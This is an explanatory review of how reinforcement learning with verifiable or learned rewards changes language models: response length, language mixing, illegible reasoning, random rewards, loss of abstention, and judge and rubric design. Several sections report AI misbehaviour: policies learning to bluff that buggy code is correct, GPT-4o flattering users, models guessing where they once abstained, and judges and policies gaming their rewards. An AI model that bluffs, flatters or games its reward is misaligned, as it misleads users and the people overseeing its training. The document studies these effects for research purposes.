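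This also casts doubt on a common explanation for why hard training questions lengthen responses. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025), a hard training set produces more wrong responses, so dividing by length pushes length up until the policy solves most questions. But within each group, GRPO gives right responses as much total positive advantage as it gives wrong ones negative advantage, even when only one response is right. The share of right responses therefore changes the size of the push, through σ, but not its direction. A simpler explanation is that hard questions need longer solutions, so the right responses to them tend to be the longer ones.

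In Han and colleagues' own training runs on mathematics, responses grew longer with ordinary GRPO too. Their derivation can explain this only if correct responses were longer than incorrect ones for at least part of the run.

### One reward, two losses

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the loss directly. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes images as well as text, with GRPO and with GSPO, and kept everything else the same, including the reward. Responses grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO.

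GSPO, a later algorithm, limits each update by the change in probability of a whole response, whereas GRPO applies the limit to each token. When a response exceeds GSPO's limit, all of its tokens drop out of the update. Liu and colleagues set the limits so that wrong responses drop out more often than right ones, as is common practice. Most of the remaining responses are right, and among the right ones, dividing by length favours short responses.

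The GRPO and GSPO losses both divide by response length, yet length moved in opposite directions, so the division alone does not determine whether responses grow or shrink. Liu and colleagues consider its effect in GRPO "not very significant", because right and wrong responses roughly balance there, and see a serious problem only when clipping upsets the balance. They did not vary the clipping separately from the rest of GSPO, so this explanation remains an interpretation. GSPO's shorter responses scored only slightly lower on average across six benchmarks with images, at 43.6 compared with 44.0 for GRPO.

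Their correction multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division. They call the result LUSPO and compared it with GSPO on two text models:

| Model | Loss | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
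| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

The new loss made responses 51% and 63% longer, and accuracy rose. So a bias in the loss can also keep responses short when longer ones would be more accurate.

The training questions also affect response length. GSPO shortened responses when the image model trained on a dataset called ViRL39K, but lengthened them when Liu and colleagues kept the same loss and added DAPO-MATH-17K, whose questions require more complex reasoning.

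### The KL penalty in PPO

PPO implementations usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward at every token, so a longer response accumulates a larger total penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that this may implicitly penalize length and keep responses from growing. For example, if the penalty averages 0.0001 per token, a response of 1,000 tokens loses 0.1 and one of 10,000 tokens loses 1.0, equal to the reward for a right answer.

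GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss as a separate term, so the penalty does not accumulate in the reward as a response gets longer. By choosing GRPO, DeepSeek removed a restraint on length without adding any incentive for longer responses. Comparing R1-Zero with an older model trained by PPO exaggerates how much a verifiable reward encourages long responses, because the algorithm differs too.

### Length under a learned reward

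Responses grew longer in reinforcement learning well before reasoning models existed. Wang and colleagues summarize a study by Singhal and others, which found that when models were trained on human preferences, much of the gain in reward came from longer responses rather than better ones. They also cite work showing that reward models, and the preference data used to train them, often favour longer responses.

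Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, show how strong this effect still is. They trained two Qwen3 models on general chat prompts with GRPO and a learned reward model from the Skywork family. They also tried a method of their own, GR3, that lowers the reward of longer responses:

| Model and training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
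|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's responses on Arena-Hard, while GR3 kept it almost unchanged and reached a higher score. The smaller model got worse on AlpacaEval as its responses nearly tripled in length. Length may bias the language models that judge both benchmarks, but the shorter responses won every comparison here, so almost none of the added length was necessary.

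GR3 multiplies the reward R of each response by a factor that depends on its length ℓ and the average length ℓ̄ of its group:

R × 1 / (1 + α ℓ/ℓ̄)

With α = 0.33, the value Li and colleagues chose, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward, one half as long keeps 86%, and one twice as long keeps 60%. A wrong answer with a reward of zero still gets zero, however short it is.

Most earlier methods subtract a length penalty from the reward, so the policy can raise its score by writing less even when it solves nothing. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If four wrong responses have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and each loses a tiny amount of reward per token, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however small the penalty. Without the penalty, this group would produce no update. Li and colleagues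 found that subtracting a length penalty quickly shortened responses and lowered the task reward at every strength they tried.

### What length penalties cost on verifiable tasks

Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and on code. It was a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, so it already wrote long responses at the start. The table gives the score on each benchmark, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

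| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4 (13,213) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4 (14,032) | 44.7 (12,540) | 46.9 (8,582) |
| AMC 2023 | 89.8 (6,385) | 90.3 (7,256) | 93.0 (3,090) |
| MATH-500 | 92.1 (3,994) | 92.1 (5,006) | 94.0 (1,764) |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.7 (11,496) | 42.4 (10,956) | 41.6 (7,504) |
| MultiPL-E | 69.7 (4,121) | 71.1 (4,794) | 70.9 (2,127) |

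Ordinary GRPO shortened responses on the three hardest benchmarks, where accuracy rose by about five points, and lengthened them on the three easier ones, where accuracy rose by at most 1.4 points. On MATH-500, responses used 25% more tokens with no gain in accuracy. This looks like the overthinking that DeepSeek describes. The GRPO formula that Li and colleagues print does not divide by response length, so if their code matches it, such division did not cause this growth.

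GR3 used 28% fewer tokens than GRPO on AIME 2024 and 65% fewer on MATH-500, and scored higher on both. It scored slightly lower than GRPO on code. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter responses concentrate the learning signal on the steps that matter, but they have not tested this separately.

Other ways of limiting length cost more accuracy. Li and colleagues compared several after 800 training steps:

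| Training | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Fixed limit, about 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Fixed limit, about 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Charge relative to the group, weight 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Charge relative to the group, weight 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
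| GR3 | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

A fixed length limit hurt performance on the hard competition problems, which need long solutions, but hardly affected MATH-500. The relative length penalty had the opposite effect. It applies only to correct responses and depends on how each one's length compares with the average for its group. When every response to an easy question is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, so the policy learns only to be brief. This probably explains the drop of up to 27 points on MATH-500.

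GR3 has a milder version of this problem. Li and colleagues discard groups in which every response earns the full reward, but a long right answer can still score below its group's average. In a group of eight, for example, seven responses might be right and one wrong, all the same length except for one right response that is twice as long. With α = 0.33, the long response earns 0.63 and the group averages 0.66, so training makes the long response slightly less probable. Li and colleagues therefore set α by checking, early in training, that a fully correct response of average length would almost never score below its group's average.

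Other groups had trained four models to be concise, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. These models scored between 47.9 and 51.7 on AIME 2024, while the starting model scored 52.4. Their training data and methods differed, so the lower scores do not isolate the effect of the length penalties.

### How much comes from the reward and how much from the loss

In Li and colleagues' chat experiments, the learned reward caused nearly all of the growth in length, since a modest length penalty removed most or all of it and scores rose. An exact checker has no such bias toward long answers, but it also doesn't penalize length, so responses can still grow wherever longer ones are even slightly more often right.

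Changing what earns credit can lengthen responses further, even on tasks with exact answers. Han and colleagues' method uses a teacher model to find the first mistake in a wrong response and spares the tokens before it from the full penalty. Responses averaged 1,506 tokens and average accuracy in mathematics was 65.66%, compared with 1,279 tokens and 61.68% for GRPO. When the correct steps before the mistake earned as much credit as a right answer, length rose to 1,959 tokens and accuracy fell to 63.98%. The policy could then earn more credit by writing more correct steps before its mistake, whether or not they helped to solve the problem.

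The loss can change response length by a similar amount or more while the reward stays fixed, as the 51% and 63% increases with LUSPO show. Whether the loss lengthens responses depends on how the code averages over tokens, which responses it clips, and how the lengths of right and wrong responses compare.

R1-Zero's jump in response length at step 8,200 came from the reward and the token limit together, because longer responses could now finish and earn a reward. The steady growth before that probably also came mostly from the reward, since accuracy rose with length and the published formula does not divide by response length. DeepSeek did not publish a run with the same reward and a different loss, so it is unknown how much the loss added.

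## Changes in language, style and confidence that the reward does not see

An answer checker gives the same reward to a clear derivation and to one that changes language halfway through, if both end in the right answer. Training can still change how the policy writes, because GRPO raises the probability of every token in a rewarded response.

In a group of 16 responses of which eight are right, each right response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If four responses contain some Chinese and three of those four are right, their average advantage is +0.5, and the update makes Chinese more likely. If Chinese helps with such problems, this will happen in group after group. But it may also be chance, in which case the updates average out to zero over many groups but rarely cancel exactly, and the reward does nothing to reverse the drift that remains. Only the KL penalty pulls the policy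 back, and DeepSeek set it very low.

### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1

The base model behind R1-Zero had learned from text in many languages, above all English and Chinese. DeepSeek noticed mixing especially when the training prompts came in several languages. To stop it, the company added a language-consistency reward when it trained R1:

R_language = words of the chain of thought in the target language / all words of the chain of thought

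The language reward is added directly to the total reward. A chain of thought with 100 foreign words out of 2,000 earns a language reward of 0.95 instead of 1, a small loss compared with the full point for a right answer. But in a group of 16 right answers where only one mixes languages, dividing by the standard deviation gives that response an advantage of about −3.87, however small the difference in reward. The language reward therefore has the most influence on questions where all the responses get the same score from the answer check.

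DeepSeek tested the language consistency reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model that also mixes languages during reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that consistency gradually declined during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, mathematics scores were comparable and coding scores were slightly lower. Mixing languages may have helped a little with coding, or adding any second reward may reduce performance on the first. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer readable text.

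The formula counts only which language the words belong to. A chain of thought made of meaningless English would get full marks.

R1-Zero also came to use more words that suggest reflection, a change DeepSeek welcomed. Three experts listed such words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and their number rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek takes this as a sign that R1-Zero learned to reflect. The count is weaker evidence than it seems, because responses also grew longer, and a longer response contains more of most words. The late rise in "wait" also falls close to step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit.

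### How readable the reasoning stays

Researchers disagree about what to measure when assessing legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that earlier studies asked either a strong language model or human readers whether a chain of thought was readable. A chain of thought can pass such a test sentence by sentence and still skip a step that only a strong model could fill in.

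*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a study of 14 models by the researcher Jozdien, provides the most direct comparison of models with and without this kind of training. In their reasoning, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a Qwen reasoning model, often produced nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters, then returned to coherent prose in the final answer. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model with R1, almost never did this. The illegible passages appeared mostly late in the reasoning, and more often on harder questions.

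Jozdien also tested whether the strange text helped the model answer. When a model had to answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell heavily. But across many responses to the same question, illegible reasoning had no real correlation with performance. Both results can hold if the model uses the strange text but would have done just as well with ordinary text. The second result matters more for training, because GRPO compares responses to the same question. If illegible responses are right as often as legible ones, the answer check neither favours nor removes illegible text.

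The size of the effect is in doubt. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a rerun of the R1 experiment on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with the same code but a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score was 2.30, compared with 4.30 in the original. No response scored above 5, whereas 29.4% of the original responses scored above 7. Another researcher reported similar trouble reproducing the R1 result. So the way a company runs a model can change how readable its reasoning is, and some of the gap between V3 and R1 may not come from training.

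A comment on the forum post *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is an efficient private notation, since it repeats a word, and thinks o3's language drifted because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person. That explanation fits the chance pushes described above, but nobody has published the training run that would confirm it.

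Readable text may also have little to do with how the model got its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures whether the chain of thought affects the answer and whether an outside reader could reach the same answer from it. Rewarding correct answers alone does not ensure either. Fine-tuning on a small set of good worked solutions before reinforcement learning improved both substantially. Adding both properties to the reward also improved them substantially, while maintaining final accuracy. Like DeepSeek's language reward, this second method required the designers to specify what they wanted to keep.

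Long runs can damage more than style. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* studies a 30-billion-parameter model that, like R1, uses only part of its network for each token. Over time, the code that generates responses and the code that computes the updates assigned increasingly different probabilities to the same tokens. The paper attributes this to training techniques that give individual tokens the wrong credit and so add hidden preferences to the objective. In severe cases of such instability, a model can lose general language ability even if the verifier has no flaws.

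### What random rewards change

Such side effects are easier to isolate when the reward has nothing to do with the answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, replacing the true reward with worse and worse substitutes. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| A response earns the reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
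|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matches an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Other model families responded differently. The two OLMo2 models improved clearly only with true rewards and stayed roughly flat with wrong-answer and random ones. Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse. Even for Qwen, the substitute rewards changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended.

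Much of the Qwen gain came from a change in style. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with Python and 28.0% without. Under the random reward, the share of responses with Python rose to as much as 95.6%. Using Python on every problem, at the same 60.9% accuracy, would have added 11.5 points, a little over half of the gain. Shao and colleagues made a similar calculation across several rewards and attribute 58.3% of the average gain to problems on which the policy switched from plain language to Python. With the true reward, Python use also rose at first, but fell again as the policy got better at solving problems in plain language.

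The habit of writing Python hurts other policies. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B wrote Python in 98% of its responses. Those responses were correct 21.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for responses without Python. Reinforcing a policy's existing habits therefore helps or harms it depending on what those habits are.

It is less clear why a coin-toss reward should push the policy in any direction, since its average advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping rule. With the usual limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, a token with probability 0.8 can rise to 0.96 before clipping stops it, while a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Behaviours that are already common can therefore gain more probability. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off in three different ways, Python use and accuracy no longer rose together, though single runs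 still went up or down by chance. If this explanation is right, the algorithm pushes a policy towards its already common behaviours under any reward, including a perfect one. The push would have been weak in the first stage of R1's training, where the limit was 11.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a competing explanation, that such training makes Qwen2.5 retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.60% of MATH-500 from the opening of each problem, while a Llama model completed 3.80%. If this explanation is right, the policy drifts from solving problems to recalling their answers. An answer checker rewards both equally, so only new problems would reveal the change.

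*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither clipping nor contamination is the main reason random rewards can improve accuracy. It derives that clipping carries no useful signal under random rewards and mainly makes the policy's outputs less varied, which does not by itself improve accuracy. It also reports gains for Llama and QwQ models, where contamination is a less likely cause. In the paper's own model, the effect of random rewards depends on how accurate the policy already is. A policy that is usually right produces few wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, so random rewards harm it less. On this view, noisy rewards are more dangerous for weaker policies, but any policy's outputs may become less varied.

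Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. Shao and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model was very sensitive to the prompt, and that even irrelevant placeholder text could raise its score. A policy that only learns to cope with an awkward prompt will therefore appear to have learned mathematics. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the baselines in several such papers, including Shao and colleagues', with official or standardized scores.

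Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, put these explanations to the test with arithmetic problems they had generated themselves, so memorized benchmark answers could not explain the gains. They took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general training and one from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of selected, task-focused text. Each version wrote a set of responses. Both versions then trained on both sets, with identical coin-toss rewards, in 16 runs per combination:

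| Responses from | Policy in training | Accuracy at start | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same responses and rewards. Chen and colleagues' account cannot explain this difference, because the number of wrong answers rewarded by accident was the same. The prompt also mattered. In another experiment, which used random tokens as questions, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept the usual instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without that instruction, no run got above 23%. Mao and colleagues conclude that random updates can bring out abilities the model already has,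 if the prompt triggers them.

Luck also had a large effect on these averages. In the second row of the table, one of the 16 runs gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. A surprising change in behaviour in a single run is therefore poor evidence about the reward used.

### Answering instead of abstaining

Because an answer checker pays nothing for an honest "I don't know", training may turn abstentions into guesses. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, looked for the effect on factual questions, which are unlike the mathematics and code in most such training. They counted the questions that each model left unanswered. For the questions that all the compared models of one size had attempted, they measured accuracy and calibration error, the average gap between a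 model's confidence and how often it is right:

| Model | Unanswered | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| The same size, fine-tuned on R1's outputs | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| The same size, with reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
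| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| The same size, fine-tuned on R1's outputs | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| The same size, with reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |

All the reasoning models answer far more questions, but Tu and colleagues report that accuracy on the newly attempted ones was modest, so many abstentions became wrong answers.

The table does not show that verifiable rewards caused this. Nearly all of the Qwen models' drop in abstention had already appeared after fine-tuning on R1's outputs, and the models with reinforcement learning are no worse calibrated than the fine-tuned ones. R1's tendency to answer everything may have started with the answer checker and passed to the Qwen models by imitation, but R1 went through several kinds of training, so this can't be confirmed from these figures. R1's better calibration may also be overstated, because the shared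 questions exclude those that V3 declined, where overconfidence would be most likely to show.

Other results on unfamiliar prompts are mixed. On IFEval, a test of following instructions about format, R1 scored 83.3, below V3's 86.1, even though DeepSeek had included instruction data late in R1's training. Tu and colleagues cite work in which models overfit to the few kinds of instruction that a program can check, but the same work found that verifiable rewards can help models follow new instructions more precisely. In the worst case, Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 after training with a faulty reward rule whose errors depended partly on the format of the answer.

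### When a checker teaches bluffing

Some claims can be checked in only one direction. For example, a test can confirm that a program has a bug, but passing tests do not prove that it has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) works out what a policy learns from a reward that relies on such one-sided checks.

In one of their tasks, the policy sees a Python function and says whether it is correct. "Correct" always earns b, since the reward has no way to verify it. "Buggy" earns r if the policy also gives an input on which the function fails, and nothing otherwise. On a buggy program, then, "correct" is a bluff that always pays, while an honest attempt pays only with probability p, the policy's success rate at finding such an input. GRPO favours whichever earns more on average, so honesty should win when

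p × r / b > 1

One of their code models, with 3 billion parameters, had p = 0.735 before reinforcement learning. Rewarding both verdicts equally gives a ratio of 0.735, which encourages bluffing. An honest "buggy" would need at least 1.36 times the reward of the other verdict.

The correct programs complicate this. "Correct" is the right answer there, and each update that reinforces it also makes the bluff more likely on buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov add a term κ for this pull, and the condition becomes

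p̃ × r / b > 1 + κ

where p̃ is the success rate with more weight on programs for which the policy still gives both verdicts. Once the policy almost always says "correct" about correct programs, the rewards in those groups are equal, the updates stop and κ falls. A run just above the threshold can therefore begin by bluffing more and recover later. On code, honesty dropped nearly to zero before it came back.

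The success rate also changes, because the policy gets better at finding bugs as it trains. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the policy's original success rate. They used their main task, logic puzzles in which the policy says whether a statement follows from given facts, and deliberately rewarded one of the two verdicts without proof. At a starting ratio of 0.95, the share of honest verdicts on puzzles where bluffing was possible fell in all four checker runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All the lottery runs collapsed. The two rewards had the same expected value at the start, so a developer could not have distinguished them by the untrained policy's average reward.

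Raising the reward for honesty helps only up to a point. At a ratio of 3, the two code models learned to report bugs that did not exist, and called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. Starting with a high ratio and lowering it once the policy had improved worked better. On harder logic puzzles, three runs that ended at a ratio of 0.92 kept honesty at 67% or more this way, while policies trained at 0.92 throughout ended at 47% or less.

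The same rule applies to rewarding "I don't know", an obvious remedy for the lost abstentions. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct correctly solved 70.1% of the training problems it answered. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, then by this rule the policy would earn more on average by declining every problem than by answering once the reward for abstaining exceeds about 0.70. A reward of 0.5 would favour answering a problem that the policy solves 80% of the time and declining one it solves 20% of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov measured only how many problems the policy answered, so we don't know whether it declines the right ones.

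No run in the seven settings ended in collapse above a ratio of 1. The policies had at most about 4 billion parameters, and the runs used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, a step that would move the threshold. On one set of logic puzzles, a policy collapsed into bluffing, but a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal states before reinforcement learning could still read the true answer from the collapsed policy's states, so the reward had changed what the policy said more than what it represented.

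### A reward that favoured flattery

DeepSeek had to add a reward to keep the language of its policy stable. At OpenAI, by contrast, rewards based on people's reactions changed the tone of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. An update on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

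OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked useful on their own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. It did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is a matter of the company's judgment.

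Here the reward did respond to the behavior that drifted, and people liked the change at first. Automated evaluations and small user trials looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

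## Building a reward for tasks that no program can check

OpenAI could not simply have replaced its user ratings with an answer key, because most requests to a chatbot have none. No program can tell whether medical advice is sound, or whether a proof in ordinary English holds. To use reinforcement learning on such tasks, developers usually put a language model's judgment into the reward. The main designs differ in what the model receives and what it returns:

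| Design | Input | Output | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative reward model | Prompt, one or more responses | Critique, then a score for each response | The score |
| Pairwise judge | Prompt, two responses | The better response | Comparisons won |
| Rubric judge | Prompt, response, list of criteria | A mark for each criterion | Average of the marks |
| Judge with a reference answer | Prompt, response, reference answer | Verdict or score | The verdict or score |
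| Probability reward | Prompt, the policy's reasoning, reference answer | Probability of each token of the reference | Average probability |

### A critique and then a score

Three months after R1, DeepSeek published a design of the first kind. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model with 27 billion parameters. Given a prompt and any number of responses, the model writes principles for judging responses to that prompt, then critiques the responses by those principles. It then scores each response with a whole number from 1 to 10, which a program extracts from the text.

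Liu and colleagues trained the judge in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on sampled critiques whose scores agreed with existing labels, then trained it with GRPO. During GRPO, the judge receives a reward of +1 if it gives the highest score to the response labelled best, and −1 otherwise. If the second of three responses is labelled best, scores of 6, 8 and 7 earn +1, while 8, 8 and 5 earn −1 because the first two responses tie.

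This is a rule-based reward, since a program compares the scores with a label, but most of the labels are preferences. They came from DeepSeek's own data and from public collections, including UltraFeedback, which contains language models' judgments. Liu and colleagues relabeled part of UltraFeedback because of quality problems. Only the labels for mathematics questions came from checking answers. Preferences therefore still determine the reward for writing, but they now act on the policy through a judge trained to match them.

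The judge can drift as well. Liu and colleagues tried four KL coefficients and found that the largest was the most stable, at 0.08, or 80 times the value in R1-Zero's run. When the coefficient was too small, the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of test, such as ordinary chat and harmlessness, and became biased towards other domains.

The rule also doesn't check the critique, so any text that ends in the right scores earns the full reward, even if the scores don't follow from it. While collecting data for the first stage, Liu and colleagues sometimes told the model which response was best. The model then sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

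Writing before scoring does have a measurable benefit. Without the principles, DeepSeek-GRM's average over four benchmarks fell from 69.9 to 67.5. The text also varies from one sample to the next, so a developer can run the judge several times and add up the scores. A conventional reward model returns the same number every time. Liu and colleagues trained one from the same base model on compatible data, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The last column uses 32 samples and a second learned model, which predicts whether each critique reached the right verdict and discards the worse half:

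| Benchmark | Conventional reward model | DeepSeek-GRM, one sample | DeepSeek-GRM, 32 samples, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Bench (chat, reasoning, safety) | 81.7 | 86.0 | 90.4 |
| PPE Preference (crowdsourced preferences) | 68.3 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| PPE Correctness (tasks with a right answer) | 66.7 | 59.8 | 63.2 |
| RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 57.9 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 | 72.8 |

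The generative model's advantage comes from two of the four benchmarks, and much of it from safety. On RMB's harder harmlessness test, it picked the best response 57.0% of the time, compared with 33.6% for the conventional model. On correctness, it scored 59.8, not far above the 50 expected from guessing. The conventional model did better on both correctness and crowdsourced preferences, even when the generative model used 32 filtered samples.

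Extra samples bring diminishing returns. Without the filter, eight samples averaged 70.6 and 32 averaged 71.0. Repeating a judgment removes random errors but not those that the judge makes every time. Even different judges share many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

All these scores were measured on fixed responses. Liu and colleagues left using DeepSeek-GRM as a reward in reinforcement learning for future work, partly because a judge that writes text is much slower than one that returns a number.

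### Choosing between two responses

A pairwise judge receives two responses and picks the better one, usually after writing a comparison. Most preference data has the same form, so the judge can be trained simply by rewarding it when it picks the response labelled as better.

GRPO needs a number for each response. One way to get it from comparisons is to compare the responses in a group with each other and count each one's wins. For DeepSeek's groups of 16, comparing every pair takes 120 judgments, while scoring each response on its own takes 16. Comparing each response with one fixed alternative takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair, but the result then depends on the alternative.

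Liu and colleagues point out that a pairwise judge can't declare a tie by default, so it has to name a winner even when two responses are equally good. In a group of two, the winner then gets an advantage of +1 and the loser −1. Random choices would cancel out over many groups, but a slight preference for, say, longer responses would not. In their tests, a pairwise judge with the same base model as DeepSeek-GRM and nearly the same training averaged 67.8, about two points lower than DeepSeek-GRM.

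### Marking against a rubric

A rubric replaces the question of how good a response is with several narrower ones. The judge receives the prompt, the response and a list of criteria written for that prompt. It marks each criterion, and a program combines the marks. In the simplest version, which *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, each mark is 0 or 1 and the reward is their average. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, has the judge give marks from 0 to 4 and weights the criteria by importance:

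R = Σ w s / Σ w

where w is the weight of a criterion and s its mark divided by 4.

Suppose a person who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. An invented rubric with three criteria, and the marks for two responses, might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that taking both raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | 4 | 0 |
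| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Response A scores (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.65, and response B scores (5 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 0.50. If the group contains only these two responses, A gets an advantage of +1 and B gets −1.

Now suppose the judge can only answer yes or no and says yes only when a response fully meets a criterion, and the program ignores the weights. A then meets one of the three criteria and B meets two, so the advantages change sign and training favours the response that leaves out the warning. The judge made no mistake in either case, so the formula that combines the marks deserves as much scrutiny as the judge. The rubric's share of the total reward is a further choice. In *DEEPRUBRIC* it is only half, and the rest comes from format, citations and use of the search tool.

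Rubrics have practical advantages over a single score. The criteria can vary by prompt, such as a warning about bleeding for one and a consistent narrator for another. A doctor can read the medical rubric and correct it before training, which nobody can do with the weights of a conventional reward model. Narrow questions may also suit smaller judges. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a judge with 8 billion parameters that writes a yes or no for each criterion. It also tests a version in which the judge writes no verdict, and a simple classifier uses the judge's internal state to estimate the probability that the response meets the criterion.

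A rubric also adds a new source of error. Gupta and Joshi distinguish misspecified criteria from wrong verdicts, and more accurate judging can fix only the wrong verdicts. If the rubric omits the risk of bleeding, even a perfect judge would reward response B.

### Training a model to write the rubrics

A large training run needs more rubrics than experts can write, so developers train models to write them. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) trains a model to write a rubric from the prompt alone. A fixed judge then applies the rubric to two responses, one of which a preference dataset marks as better. The rubric writer gets a reward of 1 if the preferred response scores higher and 0 if it ties or scores lower, and GRPO updates the writer using these rewards. If the dataset marked response A to the warfarin question as better, the weighted rubric would get a reward of 1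 and the unweighted one 0.

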